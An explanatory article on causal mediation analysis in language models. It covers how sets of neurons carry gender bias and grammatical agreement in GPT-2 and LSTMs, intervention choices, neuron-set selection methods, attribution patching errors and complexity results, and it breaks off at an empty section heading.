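# Sets of neurons as causal mediators of gender bias and grammar in language models

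## What does it mean for a set of neurons to mediate a behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It computes these probabilities from the text through many thousands of intermediate numbers, which researchers call neurons. A set of neurons mediates a behaviour if a change in the text alters the probabilities through those neurons. To test this, researchers keep the text the same, overwrite the values of only the chosen neurons, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how much the probabilities change.

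Most of this work concerns two behaviours. One is gender bias. For example, after "The nurse said that", a model may give "she" a far higher probability than "he". The other is grammatical agreement, where a verb must match its subject in number even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy". Both suit the method because they can be measured by comparing the probabilities of two words, and a small edit to the text can change which word is more likely.

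### From words to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a running sum. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two further lists to the one at each position. An attention block adds information from the positions up to and including that one, and a small feedforward network, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. Writing $x^{l}$ for the list after layer $l$:

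$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into one score $s_w$ for each word $w$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

It follows that $p(\text{he})/p(\text{she}) = e^{s_{\text{he}} - s_{\text{she}}}$. This ratio depends only on the gap between the two words' scores, and adding a fixed amount to the gap multiplies the ratio by a fixed factor.

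### What counts as a neuron

An activation is the value of one of a language model's intermediate numbers when the model processes a particular text. Studies differ on which of these numbers they call neurons.

Some researchers count each coordinate of a layer's output, the list $x^{l}$, as a neuron. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought mediation analysis to language models, does this for GPT-2, a family of transformers that OpenAI released in 2019. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) counts the same way but calls the coordinates "units". The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with 1,600 coordinates each, which makes 76,800 units.

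Others look inside the MLP. There the model multiplies the incoming list by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number separately. The outputs of $g$ are the neurons $n_u$, and each one scales a fixed vector $w_u$ that the MLP contributes to the sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)$$

Ferrando and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for these values. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) also studies neurons inside the MLP, but in a newer type of model where each neuron is the product of two terms, $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)$. The first term passes through the nonlinear function SiLU and then scales the second.

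The earliest experiments used an older kind of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which takes in one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The model that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, dissected has two layers of 650 units. Each unit holds a memory value $C_t$ and updates it at every word:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

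The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value the unit keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1. A unit can therefore store "the subject was singular" across several words if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate stays near 0.

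The choice affects what a single neuron is likely to represent. Inside an MLP, the function $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, and Ferrando and colleagues explain why this makes single coordinates more likely to have their own meaning. In a purely linear network, one could rotate all the coordinates of an intermediate list and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no coordinate would be special. With $g$ in between, the same rotation would generally change the output. Layer outputs are sums with no such function applied to them, so there is less reason to expect one of their coordinates to match one concept. Their values also carry over from layer to layer, since each layer only adds to the previous layer's output. Vig and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, where some coordinates had a similar effect through several consecutive layers. A set that spans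 several layers may therefore contain near-copies of one value.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), uses the broadest definition, in which a neuron is one coordinate of any activation vector anywhere in the network. This covers all the cases above, but "1% of the neurons" can still refer to quite different objects in different studies.

### Why finding information is not enough

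Before interventions became common, researchers mostly used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information. Vig and colleagues object that this shows only a correlation, because the information may be there by coincidence and have no influence on the output. It is also hard to separate what the model learned from what the probe itself learned.

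The LSTM study shows the difference. Lakretz and colleagues could recover the subject's number from the network's activity even after leaving out two particular units, at least for the first few words after the subject, so a probe would find number in many places. But when they set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn, only zeroing those two consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences, where a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb.

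Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that talk of neurons "encoding" a stimulus suggests a causal role that recordings alone cannot establish, especially since experimenters record only a tiny fraction of the cells. They list four things that together make a claim of mediation believable:

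- correlation: the neurons' activity goes along with the stimulus and the behaviour;
- necessity: the behaviour disappears when the neurons are off;
- sufficiency: the behaviour appears when the neurons are on;
- exclusion: the same activity does not run in parallel somewhere else.

Jones and Kording say such experiments are rare, and generally impossible in typical work on mammals. The first three are easy in an artificial network, because a researcher can record every activation and overwrite any of them. Exclusion is still hard to show because it is a claim about all the neurons outside the set.

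### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

The definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

Let $x$ stand for giving the drug and $x^*$ for withholding it, $Y$ for the outcome and $Z$ for the amount of aspirin. $Z_x$ is the amount a patient would take if given the drug, and $Z_{x^*}$ the amount without it. Averaging over patients, Pearl defines three effects:

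$$\text{Total} = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$$
$$\text{Direct} = E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$
$$\text{Indirect} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

The direct effect is the change in the patient's health when they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it, so the change must come from the aspirin.

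In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in other systems they may not. In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing alone, the indirect effect is zero too. But the total effect is a cure, because a patient on the drug takes both. Neurons can interact in the same way. A neuron that has no effect by itself may be necessary in combination with others, and testing neurons one at a time will miss it.

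These quantities are hard to estimate in real patients because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug, and much of Pearl's paper is about the assumptions that make it possible to estimate them anyway. With a language model, as Vig and colleagues point out, one can run the same sentence under any intervention and compute the effects directly. The edit to the text corresponds to the drug, the neuron to the aspirin, and the next-word probabilities to the patient's health.

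### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues measure bias as a ratio, with the word that goes against the stereotype on top:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

A value of 1 means no preference. In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y = 3.1/22.4 \approx 0.14$. They then replace "nurse" with "man". Now "he" gets 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, and $y = 31.5/2.4 \approx 13.1$. Because the ratio varies so much between prompts, they express each effect as a proportional change instead of Pearl's plain difference:

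$$\text{Total effect} = \frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(Without the rounding of the two ratios, the result is about 93.8.) The edit makes the ratio more than ninety times as large.

The total effect involves no particular neuron. To bring one in, the researcher runs the model on "The man said that" and stores the value that the neuron takes at the word "man". This is its counterfactual activation. The researcher then runs "The nurse said that", overwrites the same neuron at the word "nurse" with the stored value, and lets everything downstream follow from it. The text still has a nurse in it, and one number in the network comes from a man. Four runs cover all the cases:

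| Run | Text | Value of the chosen neurons | Ratio he/she |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nurse | from "nurse" | 0.14 |
| Total effect | man | from "man" | 13.1 |
| Indirect effect | nurse | from "man" | depends on the neurons |
| Direct effect | man | from "nurse" | depends on the neurons |

Suppose overwriting the neuron raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.42. The neuron's indirect effect is then 0.42/0.14 − 1 = 2, so the ratio has tripled. The model would still favour "she", because the preference flips only when the ratio passes 1, which requires an indirect effect above about 6.1. A negative indirect effect means that overwriting the neuron made the prediction more stereotyped.

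Nothing in the procedure requires a single neuron. Write $u$ for the original prompt, $u'$ for the edited one, $S$ for any set of neurons and $h_S$ for their values. The indirect effect of the set is

$$\text{IE}_S = \frac{y\big(u \text{ with } h_S \text{ set to } h_S(u')\big)}{y(u)} - 1$$

and researchers average it over many prompts. If $S$ contains several neurons, all of them take their "man" values in the same run, and the result is their joint effect. As the set grows, more of what the network computes at the word "nurse" comes from "man". If the set contains every neuron at that word, embedding included, nothing of the nurse remains, since the two prompts differ nowhere else. The joint effect then equals the total effect by definition.

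The joint effect of a set of neurons can differ greatly from the sum of their individual effects. In the smallest standard GPT-2, the indirect effects of all neurons, taken one at a time and averaged over 2,873 prompts about professions, sum to 4.0, while their joint effect is 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Some of the difference could come from the measure, which uses a ratio, because separate changes to the score gap multiply that ratio. Ten neurons that each raise it by 60% have individual effects that sum to 6, but together they multiply it by $1.6^{10} \approx 110$, an effect of about 109, even if no neuron influences another. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also held under other measures. The sum can also exceed the joint effect: if a neuron in an early layer acts only through one in a later layer, adding their individual effects counts the same influence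 twice.

The two mixed runs in the table test different claims. A large indirect effect shows that the set is enough to carry the change from "nurse" to "man" into the output, while a small direct effect shows that little of the change reaches the output without going through the set. Most studies report only the indirect effect, so a set can look important even if neurons outside it could have carried the change too.

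### Which value to put in

An intervention sets each neuron to a new value, and the choice of value determines which question the experiment answers. Mueller and colleagues compare the options.

Setting the neurons to their values from a counterfactual input, such as "man", tests whether the difference between the two inputs affects the output through these neurons. For agreement, the inputs might be "The key" and "The keys", and the measure might be the gap between the probabilities of "is" and "are". The test is precise because whatever the two inputs share stays in place. But this means that a neuron with the same value in both runs has an effect of exactly zero, even if the model could not produce a sensible verb without it. The precision also depends on the pair. "The key" and "The keys" differ only in number, whereas "nurse" and "man" differ in occupation as well as gender.

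Setting a neuron to its mean value over many texts removes what is specific to the current text and leaves a typical level. This tests the broader question of whether the output depends on anything the neuron adds in this sentence. Some researchers instead use the neuron's value on one other text, chosen at random, which Mueller and colleagues treat as a mean over a sample of one.

Setting a neuron to zero also removes its typical activation, which mean ablation keeps. Mueller and colleagues consider zero the less principled choice, since it has no special meaning for a neuron that normally sits at some other value, and the later layers may then receive an input unlike anything from training. Mean and zero ablation both identify more neurons than substituting a counterfactual value does, including irrelevant ones. In the survey's example, ablating a neuron that responds to the word "dog"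 may well lower the probability of "is" after "the dog", but we learn nothing general about agreement from this.

Setting neurons to zero removes everything they contribute, not just the behaviour being studied. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, zeroed the 50 MLP neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to stereotyped predictions of gender. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. But on prompts where the gender is a matter of fact, as with "woman" or "sister", the probability of the correct answer also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%.

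For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the 1% of units that responded most strongly to it in seven models. When they set the units' activations to zero, accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for an equal number of random units. They then repeated the test, replacing the activations with an average taken over all units on grammatical sentences. This reduced accuracy by 7.88 points for the chosen units and 5.82 for the random ones. The gap between chosen and random units therefore shrank from about six points to about two, though the researchers had picked the units in the same way. In most of the models, the average was so close to zero that the two tests were nearly the same. The results differed most in GPT-2, where the average was often not that close to zero.

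### Between the layer and the single neuron

Mueller and colleagues call a set of neurons from one activation vector a basis-aligned subspace. If we plot the value of neuron A on the horizontal axis and that of neuron B on the vertical axis, each text puts the model at one point in the plane. Overwriting A moves the point sideways, and overwriting B moves it up or down. The two axes are the basis, and a subspace is basis-aligned if we can describe it by naming axes, which here means A alone, B alone, or both (the whole plane).

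Now suppose that the model stores gender as A + B and an unrelated feature, formality, as A − B. Let "nurse" be at (−1, −1) and "man" at (1, 1). Changing only A to its "man" value moves "nurse" to (1, −1). Gender rises from −2 to 0, halfway to the "man" value of 2, and formality rises from 0 to 2, although the two words have the same formality. Changing both neurons moves gender all the way to 2 and leaves formality at 0. But this replaces everything the two neurons encode, so if the words did differ in formality, that would change too. Gender here is stored along a direction, a weighted combination of the two neurons, so no set of neurons can isolate it.

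The survey sorts mediators by how fine they are and how many there are. Whole layers are the coarsest. There are only a few dozen to try, but each holds so many features that it is hard to tell what caused an effect. Single neurons are the finest units built into the network, and a researcher can test every one, but many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words and the names of animals. Sets of neurons range from a single neuron to a whole layer. A set can capture a concept that several neurons represent jointly, though each extra neuron may add unrelated content. Directions and more general subspaces fall outside this range, and there are infinitely many of them, so finding them takes additional tools, such as a trained classifier.

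Mueller and colleagues note that few studies use sets of neurons as mediators, and they give two reasons, polysemanticity and the large number of possible sets. A group of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets. The LSTM is a small network by current standards, but the number of subsets of its 1,300 units has 392 digits.

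## How can one choose a set when there are too many to try?

The smallest standard GPT-2 has 12 layers of 768 neurons. Counting the embeddings as one more layer gives 9,984 neurons and $2^{9984}$ possible sets, a number with 3,006 digits. Fixing the size of the set in advance hardly helps. The number of different sets of 96 neurons is

$$\binom{9984}{96} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{233}$$

Even testing one neuron at a time on the 2,873 prompts that Vig and colleagues used takes 9,984 × 2,873 ≈ 28.7 million runs of the model, because each of the 9,984 neurons must be overwritten once on each prompt. Any practical method can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the sets, and which ones it skips depends on an assumption about how the effects of neurons combine.

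### Ranking, greedy search and blocks

Top-k selection assumes that the neurons with the largest effects alone also have the largest effect together:

1. Measure the indirect effect of every neuron on its own, averaged over the prompts.
2. Sort the neurons by this score.
3. Take the first $k$.

If one measurement means running all the prompts with one particular set overwritten, this costs $n$ measurements for $n$ neurons, whatever $k$ is.

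Greedy selection measures again after every choice:

1. Start with an empty set $S$.
2. For each neuron outside $S$, measure the joint effect of $S$ plus that neuron.
3. Add the neuron that gives the largest joint effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $S$ has $k$ neurons.

The first round of greedy selection takes $n$ measurements and each later round takes one fewer, so $k$ rounds take $kn - k(k-1)/2$. Choosing 96 neurons in GPT-2 small would take 953,904 measurements, or about 2.7 billion runs. Vig and colleagues were able to use greedy selection for attention heads, the parallel parts that make up each attention block, because GPT-2 small has only 144 of them and ordering them all takes 10,440 measurements. For neurons, they found that greedy selection required too much computation and used the ranking instead.

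After ranking the neurons, one still has to decide how many to take. This requires measuring the joint effect of the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, which takes another $n$ measurements. Vig and colleagues instead added neurons in blocks of 96, which covers the whole model in 104 steps but doesn't show how the joint effect changes within a block.

Greedy selection also needs fewer measurements when it adds neurons in blocks. If each round adds the best 96 neurons instead of the best one, four rounds give a set of 384 with about 39,000 measurements, compared with 3.8 million when adding one at a time. But the neurons within a block are chosen without regard to each other, so a block may consist largely of near-copies.

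### When individual scores mislead

Suppose we want the best pair from three neurons, E, F and G. E and F each have an effect of 5, but their joint effect is also 5 because they carry the same information. G adds 3 to any set. Top-2 selection picks E and F, for a joint effect of 5. Greedy selection picks E first and then G, because F would add nothing to E, for a joint effect of 8. Such duplicates are likely among layer outputs, since their values carry over from layer to layer.

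In an example with four other neurons, A and B have no effect alone but an effect of 10 together, while C and D have an effect of 1 each and 2 together. Top-2 selection picks C and D. Greedy selection also picks C and D, one at a time, because adding A or B alone at either step would add nothing.

| Neurons available | Top-2 | Greedy | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, G | E and F: 5 | E and G: 8 | E and G: 8 |
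| A, B, C, D | C and D: 2 | C and D: 2 | A and B: 10 |

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the difference between joint and individual effects. In the notation used here, the joint effect of a set is the sum of the individual effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more neurons in it:

$$\text{IE}_S = \sum_{i \in S} \text{IE}_i + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \geq 2} I_T$$

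For a pair, $I_T$ is the joint effect minus the two individual effects, so it is 5 − 10 = −5 for E and F, and 10 − 0 = +10 for A and B. For a larger group, it is the joint effect minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside it. Top-k selection ignores the whole second sum. Measuring the pairs alone would be a huge task, since GPT-2 small has 49.8 million of them.

The same two neurons can look like E and F in one experiment and like A and B in another. Suppose either neuron alone can carry the change from "nurse" to "man". If we put their "man" values into the run on "nurse", either neuron has the full effect alone, and adding the other changes nothing. If we instead put their "nurse" values into the run on "man", overwriting one neuron has no effect because the other still carries "man", so we have to overwrite both to see an effect.

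Some of GPT-2's attention heads form such a backup system. In a task called indirect object identification, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain heads copy the right name to the output. Others do little until researchers disable those heads, and then take over the copying. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that researchers found the backup heads only by trying combinations, guided by a hypothesis about what the heads were for.

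They also ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their individual effects in both directions and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical order) was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement and 0.603 for gender bias. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the two prompts differed only in a swap of names, but 0.509 when they differed more. They explain that a component interacts little with the rest of the model when the text changes little, and an agreement prompt changes only one word from singular to plural. A ranking for agreement therefore depends much less on the direction of the experiment than a ranking for gender bias, at least for heads. But individual scores still leave out interactions among the members of the chosen set.

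### When greedy selection comes with a guarantee

For some problems, greedy selection provably comes close to the best set. The main condition is diminishing returns, or submodularity. A function $f$ on sets is submodular if adding an element $x$ to a large set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside the large one:

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B) \qquad \text{for } A \subseteq B,\ x \notin B$$

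E, F and G satisfy this, because F adds 5 on its own and nothing once E is in the set. If $f$ is also zero for the empty set and never decreases as the set grows, greedily selecting $k$ elements achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the highest value possible for any $k$ elements.

To prove the bound, let OPT be the best value and $S$ the greedy set so far. Adding all $k$ elements of the best set to $S$ would bring the value to at least OPT, because adding elements never lowers $f$. With diminishing returns, the separate gains of these elements must sum to at least the gap, OPT − $f(S)$, so at least one of them closes at least $1/k$ of it. Greedy selection takes the element with the largest gain, so each step also closes at least $1/k$ of the current gap. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$.

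Neuron sets meet neither condition. With A and B, the gap is 10 but neither neuron closes any of it alone, so the proof fails at the step that requires a single element to make progress. If the 10 were a million, greedy selection would still get 2, so no guarantee of a fixed percentage can hold.

The he/she ratio can also produce increasing returns when neurons act independently, because their effects on the ratio multiply. A violation of submodularity is therefore not by itself evidence that neurons influence one another. On a single prompt, the independent neurons with the largest individual effects still form the best set.

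The joint effect can also fall as a set grows. In the indirect object task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their values from a matching prompt that names three different people. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong names shrank by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the task shrank it by roughly 4.7, so replacing the other 118 as well restored part of the gap.

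Vig and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call their measure only "submodular-like". A randomised version of greedy selection guarantees $1/e$, or about 37%, of the best possible value for submodular functions that can fall when an element is added. Vig and colleagues kept the ordinary version because its results are easier to interpret. The randomised guarantee would not have covered cases like A and B either.

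### Scoring every neuron with a gradient

Attribution patching is a much cheaper way to estimate individual effects. For a small change in a neuron's value, the output changes by approximately that change times the slope of the output with respect to the neuron. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes when a network is trained, gives the slopes for all neurons in one backward pass. With the earlier notation, the estimated effect of neuron $i$ on an output measure $y$ is

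$$\hat{s}_i = \big(h_i(u') - h_i(u)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}$$

This method takes one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. For 2,873 prompts, that makes about 8,600 passes instead of 28.7 million runs. Mueller and colleagues point out that the scores are not strictly causal, because they are computed without changing the neuron. Researchers therefore often use the scores to shortlist neurons, which they then test by intervention.

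The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between the neuron's two values. Suppose the output stays flat until a neuron's value passes 1 and then rises one for one. Moving the neuron from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over several points between the two values. In this example, the slope is 0 for a third of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. The method needs one backward pass per point. If each neuron moves along its own path, the number of passes is again proportional to the number of neurons. Moving many neurons together needs only a few passes, but then the slope of each reflects the changes in the others.

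An early check in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimates with real interventions on the connections between a model's components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways an important component can get a score near zero. The first is saturation, where a head already gives almost all its attention to one word, so a small change makes no difference, though a large one would. The second is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 8 through a later layer, for a true effect of 2. If the slope gives an estimate of 10 instead of 8 for the indirect part, the estimated total is zero. The paper proposes computing the slopes several times, each time blocking the gradient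 at a different later layer, so that the two parts can't always cancel. This considerably improved the scores of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly.

The most detailed measurements come from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They write the error as a Taylor series. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, then

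$$\text{true effect} = \text{estimate} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The middle term depends on everything downstream of the component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between this curvature and the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and correcting with the latter made the estimates far worse. Computing the right term takes one more backward pass. They also split the change into five smaller steps and corrected each one. Their error measure covers the five components with the largest true effects and expresses the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

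| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |

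The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On factual recall, where the edit replaced a word with a random one, even the best method left errors of 32% to 64% in the five models tested. In Pythia, the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. Errors this large can change which components are selected. In GPT-2, one head known to contribute to the indirect object task ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

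For neurons inside an MLP, the correction cut the error by 56–67% when Zhang and Wang intervened before the activation function, but by only 2–7% when they intervened after it. They attribute the smaller reduction to the output being nearly linear in a neuron's value after the activation function.

Better individual estimates don't solve the problem of sets. Adding slopes predicts a joint effect of 0 for A and B, and 10 for E and F, whose true joint effect is 5. Zhang and Wang mention the missing cross terms $\delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j$, one for each pair, but leave them out because the number of passes needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components.

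Duplicates are easier to deal with. One can overwrite the neurons chosen so far, recompute all the slopes, and add the neuron with the highest new score. Once E has its new value, a copy of E further along already has its new value too, so the copy's score drops to zero. This method would still miss A and B, because each one's slope is zero until the other has changed. Choosing 96 neurons this way would take about 550,000 passes instead of 2.7 billion runs.

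### Measuring the interactions

Some recent work scores interactions directly. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, look at how much a component adds to every possible set of the others. The smallest gain is its unique contribution. The gain on its own minus the smallest gain is its redundancy, and the largest gain minus the gain on its own is its synergy. In the toy cases, this gives:

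| Neuron | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The scores separate all three kinds of neuron, but computing them exactly requires the results for all $2^n$ sets of $n$ components. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten attention heads of GPT-2, which takes 1,024 sets, and could tell redundant backup heads from pairs that work in combination. For larger numbers of components, they sample the sets. A sample may miss the set in which a component is useless, so sampling tends to make components look more unique than they are.

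Testing only pairs of neurons can miss or misattribute effects that depend on larger groups. Aghilar and colleagues give an example with three random bits and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Any two of the bits give no information about the output, but all three determine it. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair here, while others spread the three-way effect across the pairs as if it were pairwise. Testing every group of three neurons in GPT-2 small would mean testing about 166 billion groups.

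Testing two groups against each other takes far less computation, since it needs only three measurements. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) does this in medical language models, ablating a group of attention heads, a group of MLP neurons, and then both. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the groups overlap. This result comes from a single measurement, and the interactions in the other models were too small to interpret.

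### How hard is the exact problem?

No algorithm is likely to find the best set efficiently in every network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether an MLP has a set of at most a given size that is sufficient for its output on one input, or whose ablation or patching changes that output. These questions are NP-complete, so an algorithm that always answered them quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Even finding a set guaranteed to be close to the smallest size is intractable. These results apply to the worst case, and the problem may be easier for a particular trained network.

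Adolfi and colleagues also show that a weaker goal is easy to reach, provided that the full set of neurons reproduces the behaviour and the empty set does not. One puts the neurons in any order and tests the first half. If that works, one tests the first quarter, and if it fails, the first three quarters. After about 14 such tests on 9,984 neurons, one has a set that works but stops working without its last neuron. They call this set quasi-minimal. Only that last neuron is known to be necessary, and the set may contain thousands of others that are not.

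One could instead start with everything and remove neurons one at a time. This would find A and B, since removing either from the full set costs 10. But Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example where removal gets stuck. Six components compute the following values from two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$x_2, \quad x_1, \quad x_1, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad 0$$

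The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six values with ⊕. Equal values cancel, so the output is $x_2$, and the first component alone would be enough. Greedy removal can drop the constant 0, but removing any one of the other five components changes the output. The search stops with those five because it never tests removing two components with equal values together.

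Hadad and colleagues prove that removal can't get stuck in this way if the test is monotonic, meaning that a set that works still works when components are added. A single pass then ends with a set from which nothing can be removed, singly or in groups, though a smaller set may exist elsewhere in the network. Ordinary tests on sample inputs are not always monotonic. Hadad and colleagues make the test monotonic by requiring the set to work for a continuous range of inputs and of values for the components outside the set.

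Certifying a set of neurons over a whole range of inputs is slow. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, a certified search took about ten minutes and returned 16 neurons on average. A search that tested only sample inputs took a third of a second and returned 13, but only 19% of its sets remained valid over the whole range. Hadad and colleagues used small image networks because current verification tools can't handle the largest models.

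## Which neurons carry gender bias in GPT-2, and how many does it take?

In GPT-2 small, overwriting about 4% of the neurons changes the balance between "he" and "she" as much as overwriting all of them. Vig and colleagues found this set by ranking neurons by their individual effects. They also found that overwriting all the neurons together had a far larger effect than the sum of the individual effects, and concluded that neurons amplify one another. Both results are less surprising given what the intervention replaces and how the bias measure works.

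### The prompts

The 2,873 prompts combine 169 professions with 17 templates for sentence openings, such as "The nurse said that", "The nurse cried because" and "The nurse was promoted because". The professions come from an earlier dataset, in which crowd workers rated each word from −1 to 1 on two scales. Definitionality measures whether a word's meaning includes a gender, as with "actress", and stereotypicality measures whether people associate the word with a gender, as with "nurse". Vig and colleagues kept only words that GPT-2 reads as a single token. Their list has 29 female professions, 10 neutral ones and 130 male ones. They excluded eleven definitional words, such as "nun" and "policeman", from the total effects.

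Each edit replaces the profession with a word for the gender that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". The bias ratio is he/she for "nurse" and she/he for "doctor". The researchers overwrite neurons only at the profession word.

They also checked the templates by filling them with "woman" and "man" and comparing the probabilities of the pronouns. After "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", depending on the template. After "man", "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she". The expected pronoun was therefore more likely in every template, but templates with large ratios weigh much more heavily in an average.

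### How strongly the models react

The study covers four sizes of GPT-2, a compressed version called distil, and an untrained copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random weights | 117 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Distil | 82 | 6 | 131 |
| Small | 117 | 12 | 112 |
| Medium | 345 | 24 | 116 |
| Large | 774 | 36 | 97 |
| XL | 1,558 | 48 | 225 |

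In the untrained copy, changing the profession raises the ratio by only 12% on average, so the large effects must come from training. The effects don't grow steadily with model size. GPT-2 XL has about twice the effect of the others, but GPT-2 large has the smallest effect of the trained models. The logarithm of the total effect correlates moderately with the crowd workers' ratings, at 0.35 to 0.45, so GPT-2's associations only partly match what people reported.

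These averages combine two groups of professions with very different effects. For GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues report a total effect of 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for male ones, and they suggest that society sees women's professions more narrowly. But the two labels appear to be swapped. For the overall average to be 112.3, the group labelled female must contain about 85% of the prompts, and the same calculation gives 81–82% for the other models. Female professions make up only 17% of the list, or 23% with all the neutral ones included.

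The larger effect therefore probably comes from changing male professions to "woman". GPT-2 may favour "he" even after many words on the female list, such as "poet" or "photographer", in which case changing them to "man" would make little difference. Whichever label is right, one group accounts for about 98% of the average effect in GPT-2 small, so a set of neurons chosen for its average effect will mostly reflect that group.

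### Where the strongest neurons are

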